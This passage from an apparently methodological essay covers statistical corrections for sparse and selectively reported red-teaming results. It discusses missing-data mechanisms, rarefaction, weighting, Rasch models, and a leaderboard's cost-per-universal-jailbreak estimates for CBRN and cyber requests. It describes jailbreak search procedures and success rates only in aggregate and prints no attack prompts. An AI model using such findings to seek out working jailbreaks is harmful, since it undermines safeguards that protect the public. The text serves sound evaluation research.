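Even a small share of the variance can matter if each group contains many measurements. Temkit has 8,387 measurements, or about 133 per test item. A standard formula estimates how many independent measurements these are equivalent to by dividing the total by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of measurements in each group and r is the grouping's share of the variance. Temkit applies the formula to the test items and gets about 870. But each model contributes about 699 measurements on average, so applying it to the models gives only about 440. For a claim about language models in general, the models' 2.6% share therefore matters more than the test items' 6.6%.

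The same limit would apply to a red-team study with thousands of attacks on a dozen models. More attacks would improve the comparison between those models but would do little to show how other models behave.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, recommends these methods but describes them as "largely absent from AI evaluation practice". In its test on AI agents, the estimate these methods gave for the benefit of extra reasoning changed only a quarter as much with the amount of data as the estimate from a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results. This is encouraging for small datasets, although a strong prior can make estimates stable even when they are wrong.

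In Luettgau and colleagues' experiment with agents, four models attempted the same kinds of tasks, with between 789 and 4,664 results per model. On most tasks, a model succeeded either every time or never. A regression that allowed each combination of model, task and settings its own success rate predicted the data better than one that didn't. Jailbreak results may have the same pattern, with an attack working almost always on one model and almost never on another. If so, leaving out the attack-by-model term would be a serious mistake.

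### Checking the regression

The first check is a simulation with the same empty cells as the real table. Researchers choose the variances, generate artificial results for the cells that have data, and fit the regression to them. They repeat this several hundred times to measure how often the regression finds a family effect when the true attack-by-family variance is zero, and how close its estimate is when the true variance is 0.6. If the regression often finds a family effect that isn't there, its result on the real data is weak evidence.

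The simulation should also break some of the regression's assumptions. Messing tried four such violations and found that the bias stayed within 9%. A red-team version could make one family much more uniform than the others, or let researchers test mostly the attacks that had already worked on a related model.

Next, researchers should repeat the analysis with different versions of K. They might build K from family labels, ordinary responses or, for open models, internal representations. They should also try a K with zeros off the diagonal, which treats no two models as alike, and versions with the models' names shuffled. If a shuffled matrix predicts the results as well as the real one, the data provide no evidence that this kind of similarity matters. If only one of several reasonable matrices shows an effect, the result is tentative.

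A failure to find a family effect also needs careful reporting, because small studies will often miss a real one. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* sets a good example. It tested whether large differences between models could be ruled out, and concluded that no model's odds differed from the common reference by more than a factor of two, though smaller differences remained possible. A study of shared vulnerability could likewise report the largest attack-by-family variance that fits its data.

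The most convincing check is to predict results that the regression hasn't seen. Luettgau and colleagues compare regressions using WAIC, which estimates how well each would predict new results like the existing ones. This helps in choosing between sets of terms, but it doesn't test predictions for a new model or family.

To test whether models in the same family share vulnerabilities, researchers can remove one model's results, keep those of its relatives, and predict which attacks will break it. They should compare how well a regression with an attack-by-family term and one with only model and attack effects rank the attacks from most to least likely to succeed. Ranking is the best comparison because it doesn't depend on guessing the removed model's average weakness. If the attack-by-family term doesn't improve the ranking, knowing the family doesn't help researchers choose attacks, at least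 in that dataset.

Removing a whole family is a harder test. The attack-by-family term can't help because the regression has no results for estimating the removed family's effects. A similarity matrix might still help if the removed models resemble models from other families. Researchers would have to repeat the test for each family and report every result, because with only four or five families, one easy success could dominate the average.

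## Correcting for attacks that were never tried

A mixed-effects regression can correct for empty cells in a results table, but only if the recorded data explain why they are empty. Most other corrections have the same limitation, so researchers need to know why tests are missing before they choose a method. Sometimes the data support only a range of answers.

### Why a cell is empty

Suppose a research group plans to run 100 attacks on a model, puts them in random order and runs out of money after 80. The other 20 results are missing at random, because nothing about an attack affected whether the group ran it. The success rate on the 80 is a fair estimate of the rate for all 100, though slightly less precise than running them all.

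Now suppose the group runs every short attack but only a random tenth of the long ones, because long prompts cost more. These results are missing for a recorded reason. A plain average would mostly describe short attacks, but the group can calculate separate rates for short and long attacks and combine them in the right proportions. Weighting and regression do the same job when the reasons are more complicated. (The statisticians' own terms are confusing. They call the first case "missing completely at random" and this one "missing at random".)

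Results are missing not at random when their absence depends on their values, even after accounting for everything on record. For example, a paper might leave out the one model on which its attack failed. No calculation using only the published results can correct the resulting bias. Researchers have to assume something about the missing results, accept a range of possible answers, or run the tests.

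Readers can't tell from the table which case applies, because the cases differ in results that nobody has seen. For example, some jailbreak prompts timed out in one of the studies described earlier. If only their length caused the timeouts, the researchers could correct for length, but that would not be enough if a model was also more likely to time out on prompts that would have succeeded.

### Equalising the number of attempts

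Dividing the number of attacks that worked on all the models being compared by the number tried on all of them corrects for tests that are missing at random. As the follow-up example showed, it does not correct for the bias introduced when researchers retest only the attacks that succeeded.

Rarefaction, which ecologists use to compare species counts from samples of different sizes, is suited to records of whether a model ever broke on each behaviour. It estimates how many behaviours would have broken the heavily tested model if attackers had made fewer attempts. If k of the N attempts on a model succeeded on a certain behaviour, a random n of those attempts would include at least one success with probability

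1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n),

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n attempts from N. Adding up these probabilities over all behaviours gives the rarefied count.

Suppose attackers made 1,000 attempts on Model X and broke it on 20 behaviours, ten of them once each and ten of them ten times each. They made 100 attempts on Model Y and broke it on eight behaviours. A random sample of 100 attempts on X would have a 10% chance of including the success for a behaviour broken once, and about a 65% chance of including at least one success for a behaviour broken ten times. The expected count for X is therefore 10 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.65 = 7.5 behaviours, so X no longer looks weaker than Y.

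Rarefaction treats all attempts as interchangeable, so it can't correct for one model having faced better attackers or stronger attacks. It also reduces every model's sample to the size of the least tested model's, which may leave very little data.

A regression can use all the attempts by including effort as a predictor:

log(expected number of broken behaviours) = model effect + β × log(attempts).

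Researchers can enter effort as an offset, which fixes β at 1 and so assumes that doubling the number of attempts doubles the number of behaviours on which the model breaks. They can also enter it as a covariate and estimate β from the data.

The offset is usually wrong for this kind of count. For the earlier model that breaks on 1% of attempts, going from ten to 100 attempts per behaviour yields only about 6.6 times as many broken behaviours, so an offset would make a model tested with 100 attempts look about a third more robust than an identical model tested with ten. The right β for this comparison is about 0.82. Success rates per attempt don't need an offset, because they already divide by the number of attempts.

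### When weak models attract attackers

Estimating β has a different problem, because attackers may choose targets based on how easily the targets break. Effort is then partly a result of weakness, so adjusting for effort removes some of the difference that researchers want to measure.

Suppose one family's models are weaker than other models by 1 unit of log-odds on average. Each extra unit of weakness attracts more attackers, raising the logarithm of effort by 1 on average, but effort has no influence on the success rate. Effort also varies for unrelated reasons, by as much as weakness varies within a family. If researchers regress the success rate on family and effort, the regression will attribute half of the family difference to effort and estimate the difference as 0.5 instead of 1. More data wouldn't help, because the estimate would only get closer to 0.5.

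Researchers can avoid this by using a measure of effort that was fixed before anyone saw results, such as the attempts a competition assigned at random. If they have no such measure, they should report the analysis with and without the adjustment. A difference that appears in both versions is more convincing, although both could still be biased for other reasons.

### How virus researchers adjust for effort

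Studies of animal viruses have dealt with this problem on a large scale. For *Host and viral traits predict zoonotic spillover from mammals*, Olival, Hosseini and colleagues (2017) compiled 2,805 records of a virus in a mammal species, covering 754 species and 586 viruses. They measured research effort by the number of disease-related publications on each species.

Their regression for the number of viruses per wild species explained 49.2% of the deviance, a measure of variation. Research effort alone explained 31.9%, and biological factors such as geographic range explained the other 17.3%.

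Effort mattered much less for the share of each species' known viruses that also infect humans. The regression for this share used the total number of viruses as an offset and explained 33% of the deviance. Biological factors accounted for 30%, which leaves only about 3% for effort. Bats had a significantly higher share of human-infecting viruses than other mammals, even after the adjustment.

Using a share instead of a count removes much of the effect of research effort, just as dividing successes by attempts does in red teaming, but it doesn't remove bias in what people look for. Olival and colleagues found an unexpectedly high share in some mammals only distantly related to humans, and suggest that researchers may have screened marsupials mainly for viruses already known in people. A rarely tested AI model could similarly have a high attack success rate if researchers had tried only famous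 attacks on it.

Mollentze and Streicker (2020), in *Viral zoonotic risk is homogenous among taxonomic orders*, reached a different conclusion about bats. They linked each virus to the animal group that maintains it in nature, which gave 429 records, and asked whether the virus also infects humans. The number of publications about a virus explained 15.2% of the deviance. But scientists study a virus more once they know it infects people, so adjusting for publications might hide a real difference between animal groups. They therefore repeated the analysis without the adjustment. Adding the animal group still did not improve the regression, so the adjustment had not hidden a general difference.

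What the two studies counted probably explains more of their disagreement than the effort adjustment does. Researchers have detected dengue virus in at least 20 bat species, which make up 76% of its recorded hosts, but primates are the accepted wild source of human outbreaks. Olival and colleagues' data would count dengue once for every bat species, while Mollentze and Streicker counted it once, under primates. A red-team table can have the same problem if it lists one attack many times because people reworded it for several versions of the same model.

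Mollentze and Streicker did find differences between animal groups within particular virus families. For example, rhabdoviruses (the family that includes rabies) maintained by bats were more likely to infect humans. These effects explained 20.7% of the deviance, but no animal group raised the risk across many virus families. The equivalent in red teaming is a model family that is not unusually weak on average but is clearly weak to one kind of attack.

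A recent review, *Systematic Review and Meta‐Analysis of Emerging Viral Zoonotic Diseases, 2016–2026*, says the later paper attributes the excess in bats to the greater number of viruses they carry. That could explain why Olival and colleagues predicted more undiscovered human-infecting viruses per bat species (about 17) than per rodent or primate species (about 10). It can't explain the higher share, because their regression already accounted for the number of viruses.

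Adjusting for effort also can't make a sparse record complete. *Mammal virus diversity estimates are unstable due to accelerating discovery effort* tested Mollentze and Streicker's finding that groups with more animal species have more viruses, using the data available at different dates. Even with an adjustment for publications, the relationship was clear only in data from 2010 onwards. Rankings of bat species by known viruses in 2001 and 2018 had a correlation of only 0.28. Red-team researchers could run the same check by repeating their analysis on the results published up to various earlier dates.

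### Weighting the attacks that were tried

If researchers know how likely each attack was to reach a model, they can use inverse-probability weighting. An attack with a one-in-ten chance of being tested represents ten similar attacks, so its result counts ten times. If there are N attacks in total, the estimated success rate is

(1/N) × Σ (result / probability of testing),

where the sum covers the tested attacks and each result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

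This repairs the earlier example in which a researcher ran an attack on Model B only if it had broken Model A:

| | Attacks | Tested on Model B | Succeeded | Weight | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong attacks | 50 | 35 | 24.5 | 1/0.7 | 35 |
| Weak attacks | 50 | 5 | 0.5 | 1/0.1 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 25 | | 40 |

The unweighted success rate is 25 out of 40, or 62.5%. The weighted rate is 40 out of 100, which is the true 40%.

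Schnabel and colleagues applied this idea in 2016 to recommender systems' rating tables, which have similar gaps because people mostly rate things they expect to like.

The correction depends on good estimates of the probabilities. If the researcher couldn't tell strong attacks from weak ones and gave every attack the average probability of 0.4, the result would still be 62.5%. If the researcher estimated the probabilities as 0.6 and 0.2, it would be about 43%. The researcher can catch some of these errors by checking whether the weights of the tested attacks add up to roughly the total number of attacks. In the second case, they add up to 83 instead of 100.

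Weighting also makes the estimate less precise. Each weak attack counts ten times, so one extra success among the five raises the estimate by 10 percentage points. Kish's effective sample size, a standard measure of this loss of precision, is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 17.5, so the 40 tests are about as informative as 17 or 18 equally weighted ones.

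If the researcher had tested no weak attacks, reweighting the results could not account for them. The 35 strong attacks would give a 70% success rate for strong attacks but no information about weak ones. The rate over all 100 attacks could be anything from 35% to 85%. This happens in practice when outsiders can't run a whole type of attack on a closed model.

A more serious problem is that researchers can't use the weights in the table to find out whether A and B share vulnerabilities, because the weighting assumes that they don't. It is valid only if, among attacks of equal strength, the result on A doesn't help to predict the result on B. If B were an exact copy of A, all 40 tested attacks would succeed on B, and the weighted total would be 35/0.7 + 5/0.1 = 100. The estimated success rate would be 100%, but the true rate would be 40%.

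Testing B on a random sample of the attacks that failed on A avoids this assumption. The researcher could run 12 of the 60 failures on B and count each result five times. If the models are unrelated, about three of the 12 will succeed, which adds 15 to the original 25 and gives 40. If B is a copy of A, all 40 attacks that broke A will also break B and none of the 12 will, so the total is again 40. The method works in both cases because the researcher chose each attack's probability of being tested on B instead of estimating it.

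### Ranking models that faced different attacks

Item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing, was designed to compare people who answered questions of different difficulty. Its simplest version is the Rasch model. For AI models and attacks, it can be written as

chance that the model holds = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − s))),

where r is the model's robustness and s is the attack's strength. If they are equal, the model holds half the time. This is the same as a logistic regression with one effect for each model and one for each attack.

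Suppose Model X faced only strong attacks and held against 50% of them, while Model Y faced only weak attacks and held against 73%. We can compare X and Y using Model Z, which faced both kinds and held against 50% of the strong attacks and 88% of the weak ones. In log-odds, Z's rates are 0 and 2, so the strong attacks are 2 units stronger. If we assign the strong attacks a strength of +1 and the weak attacks −1, X has a robustness of 1 and Y a robustness of 0. Against an attack of strength 0, X would hold about 73% of the time and Y 50%.

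The comparison depends entirely on Model Z, or on a chain of other models, to link the two kinds of attack. Pooling studies through a shared model depends on that model in the same way.

Kang compared simple averages with a slightly more flexible version of item response theory, which also estimates how sharply each test separates good systems from bad ones. The May 2026 comparison covered four fields. The table shows how well each method's ranking correlated with the true ranking, where 1 means that they are identical:

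| Simulated field | Combinations tested | Simple average | Item response theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language tests | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Drug trials | 65% | 0.922 | 0.996 |
| Self-driving cars | 60% | 0.916 | 1.000 |
| Security products | 67% | 0.809 | 1.000 |

All four fields are simulated. The language tests use difficulties and abilities based on published scores, but the individual results are artificial there too.

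Kang also varied the share of missing tests and the spread in difficulty over 150 combinations. When the missing tests depended on difficulty, the correlation for simple averages fell as low as 0.24. When tests were missing at random, it never fell below 0.77. The correlation for item response theory stayed at 0.993 or above even with difficulty-related gaps. This is good evidence that biased gaps distort averages much more than random gaps do.

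The simulation is weaker evidence that item response theory would do as well on real data, because the simulated results came from the same formula that the method fitted. Kang acknowledges that this favours the method. Each tested combination also had 100 to 1,000 trials, while many red-team studies run an attack once.

Kang (2026), in *Reverse Item Response Theory for Sparsity-Robust Ranking in Fragmented Cancer Drug-Response Matrices*, tried the Rasch formula on real laboratory data. The table covered 28 types of cancer and 286 drugs and was almost complete, so Kang could delete entries and check whether the ranking of cancers stayed the same. With 60% of entries missing, item response theory beat simple averages by about 0.09 in correlation, whether the deletions were random or fell mostly on resistant cancers or weak drugs. The advantage was only about 0.02 when whole groups of related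 drugs were missing, which is the kind of gap red-team tables often have.

The comparison again favours item response theory, because the target was the method's own ranking of the full data. In a fairer test, which deleted some results from the table, it predicted the missing results better than four simpler methods, including one that added a drug effect to a cancer effect. But when Kang repeated the analysis on another laboratory's data, the two rankings of the 17 shared cancer types correlated at only 0.25. A method can recover a ranking well from part of a dataset even if the ranking doesn't hold in another.

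In the closest test on real jailbreak results, Helm and colleagues found that a Rasch model predicted success rates well from a few prompts. They chose those prompts at random, so their results show how well the method works with few tests, but not whether it works when the choice of tests is biased.

The Rasch model's main limitation for red teaming is that it gives each attack the same strength against every model. In the earlier example, Models Q and R were equally robust overall, but attacks suited to Q's family broke Q 70% of the time and R 10% of the time. If researchers ran only those attacks, the estimated odds of breaking Q would be 21 times those of breaking R. Running more of the same attacks would make this wrong estimate look more certain. Adding an attack-by-family effect helps only if researchers have also run attacks suited to the other family.

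### Allowing for unpublished results

If failures are less likely than successes to be published, researchers need a selection model, which jointly estimates one regression for the results and another for the chance that each result was published. Economists developed these models, and medical researchers use versions of them to combine the results of published trials.

Suppose papers report 80 attempts on Model X, of which 60 succeeded, and every success reached print. The true success rate depends on what share of failures did:

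| Share of failures published | Estimated failures | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 75% |
| Half | 40 | 60% |
| A third | 60 | 50% |
| A quarter | 80 | 43% |

The published results are identical in all four rows, so they can't show which row is right. A selection model's answer depends on additional assumptions. For example, an analyst might assume that true success rates follow a bell curve and treat a shortage of low ones as evidence of missing papers. If the true rates don't follow a bell curve, the correction will be wrong.

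A better source of information is something that affects which results are published but not the results themselves. For example, some competitions release every attempt, while researchers choose what to include in a paper. If the same attacks had been run on the same models in both settings, comparing the two would show how many failed attacks the papers left out. In practice, competitions and papers use different attacks and attackers, so differences between their results rarely reflect publication choices alone. None of the red-team studies discussed here fits a selection model.

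Researchers can still report how strong the selection bias would have to be to change their conclusion. Suppose a competition that recorded every attempt found that 50% of attacks on Model Y succeeded, while 75% of published attacks on Model X did. Model X looks weaker unless fewer than a third of the failed attacks on it were published. Readers who know the field can judge whether that is plausible.

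### Bounds that assume nothing about the gaps

The most cautious method is to fill in the empty cells with the best and worst possible results. In the small table at the start, Model A broke on two of four attacks. Model B broke on both attacks it faced, and nobody tried the other two, so its failure rate over all four is between 50% and 100%. Model C broke on two of the three it faced, so its rate is between 50% and 75%. These ranges are wide, but they show that neither B nor C is more robust than A on these four attacks.

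In the follow-up example, 25 of the 40 tested attacks broke Model B. The other 60 could all fail or all succeed, so the success rate across all 100 attacks is between 25% and 85%. The untested attacks had all failed on Model A, so they are probably no more likely to break B than the tested ones were. Under that assumption, B's rate is at most 62.5%.

The bounds also limit what the example can show about how similar the two models are. Only attacks that broke A can break both models, and the researcher ran all 40 of those on B, so exactly 25 of the 100 attacks broke both. The number expected by chance is unknown because it depends on B's overall rate. If that rate is 25%, unconnected models would share about ten breaks, and if it is 85%, they would share about 34. The observed 25 could be well above or well below the expected number, even before allowing for attack strength.

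These calculations treat every recorded result as correct and repeatable. Judge errors and chance variation would widen the bounds further. When most of a table is empty, the bounds may run from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. Bounds that wide are not very useful for ranking models, but they do show how much a precise estimate depends on its assumptions.

### Measuring the cost of a jailbreak

Researchers can also report how much effort an attack takes. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find one universal jailbreak, which it defines as an attack that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a subject area. The July 2026 report from the safety organisation FAR.AI covers five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

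They ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 designed by an expert on four models. They first tested each attack on eight requests per area. If it worked on at least half, they tested it on 24 new requests and then on the full set of 72. Most attacks never reached the later stages, but the reason is recorded. The first stage also eliminates few good attacks, since an attack that works 75% of the time has less than a 3% chance of failing it.

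The cost estimate, slightly simplified, is

price per attempt × attempts per attack × attacks tried per success × redundancy factor.

Timm and colleagues assume that the attacker screens each attack on eight requests and tests those that pass on another 95, for 103 in all. Suppose each attempt costs one cent and 20% of attacks pass the screening. The average attack then takes 8 + 0.2 × 95 = 27 attempts, or 27 cents. If one attack in 100 is universal, finding one costs $27 on average.

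The redundancy factor raises this cost if the successful attacks are near-duplicates. Ten variations on one idea are harder to find by random search than ten separate ideas, because they are all in the same part of the search space. Timm and colleagues measure how many techniques each pair of attacks has in common, then use a version of Kish's formula to estimate the number of distinct successes. If ten successes amounted to five distinct ones, the factor would be 2 and the cost would be $54.

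The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an estimated cost of $58 and $278 per jailbreak, respectively. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. For areas without a success, the report gives a lower limit of $14,200 per jailbreak, because zero successes in a sample are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an expected number of up to about three. The limit is the same for all 12 combinations of model and area without a success, so it can't be used to rank them.

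This is a better basis for comparing models than a count of published jailbreaks, because all four models faced the same 1,500 attacks at the start. But if two models broke on the same attacks and one cost ten times as much per query, that model would appear ten times as secure without being any more robust. Cost is therefore a reasonable measure for predicting what attackers can afford, but not for deciding whether two models have similar weaknesses.

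The gap between models also depends on the attacker's skill. Among the random attacks, 6.3% were universal on Grok and 1.8% on Gemini, a ratio of 3.5. Among the expert's attacks, 77% were universal on Grok and 46% on Gemini, a ratio of 1.7. The dollar estimates use only the random search and assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. They also exclude attacks that adapt to a model's responses, and such attacks could matter most for the two models that resisted everything else.

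Judge errors may explain some of the missing successes. In a check against human labels, the automated judge missed 24% of real successes overall and 33% in biology. If those misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on every biological request would average about 67% and usually fall short of the 75% threshold. The misses can't be entirely even, because the expert's attacks included ten universal biological jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. Still, the judge's errors make the lack of biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro weaker evidence of safety.

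Timm and colleagues argue that these errors don't affect comparisons between models. The large gap between the two pairs of models would probably survive a correction. But the human check included no confirmed successes from any Claude or GPT model, so the judge's miss rate on those models is unknown.

### Choosing a correction

The corrections need different data and fail in different ways:

| Method | Data needed | Main assumption | When it fails |
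|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by jointly tested attacks | Every attack run on both models, including failures | The jointly tested attacks are typical | Researchers follow up only successes |
| Rarefaction | Attempts and successes for each behaviour | Attempts are interchangeable | One model faced more skilled attackers |
| Effort as an offset | Attempts per model | Breaks rise in proportion to attempts | The count levels off as attempts rise |
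| Effort as a covariate | Attempts for many models | Effort doesn't depend on weakness | Weak models attract attackers |
| Inverse-probability weighting | The chance that each attack was tested | Recorded factors explain the gaps, and every kind of attack had some chance of a test | The weights are wrong, or some kinds of attack were never tried |
| Rasch model | Results that link all the models through common attacks | Each attack has one strength for all models | Model families have different vulnerability profiles |
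| Selection model | Published results and a model of publication | The publication model is right | Nothing but the assumed formula identifies the missing results |
| Worst-case bounds | A list of all attacks, tested or not | The recorded results are correct | Many cells are empty, so the range is too wide to use |
| Cost per jailbreak | Prices, attempts and successes from a common search | The search resembles what attackers do | Prices or attackers' skills differ, or the judge misses successes |
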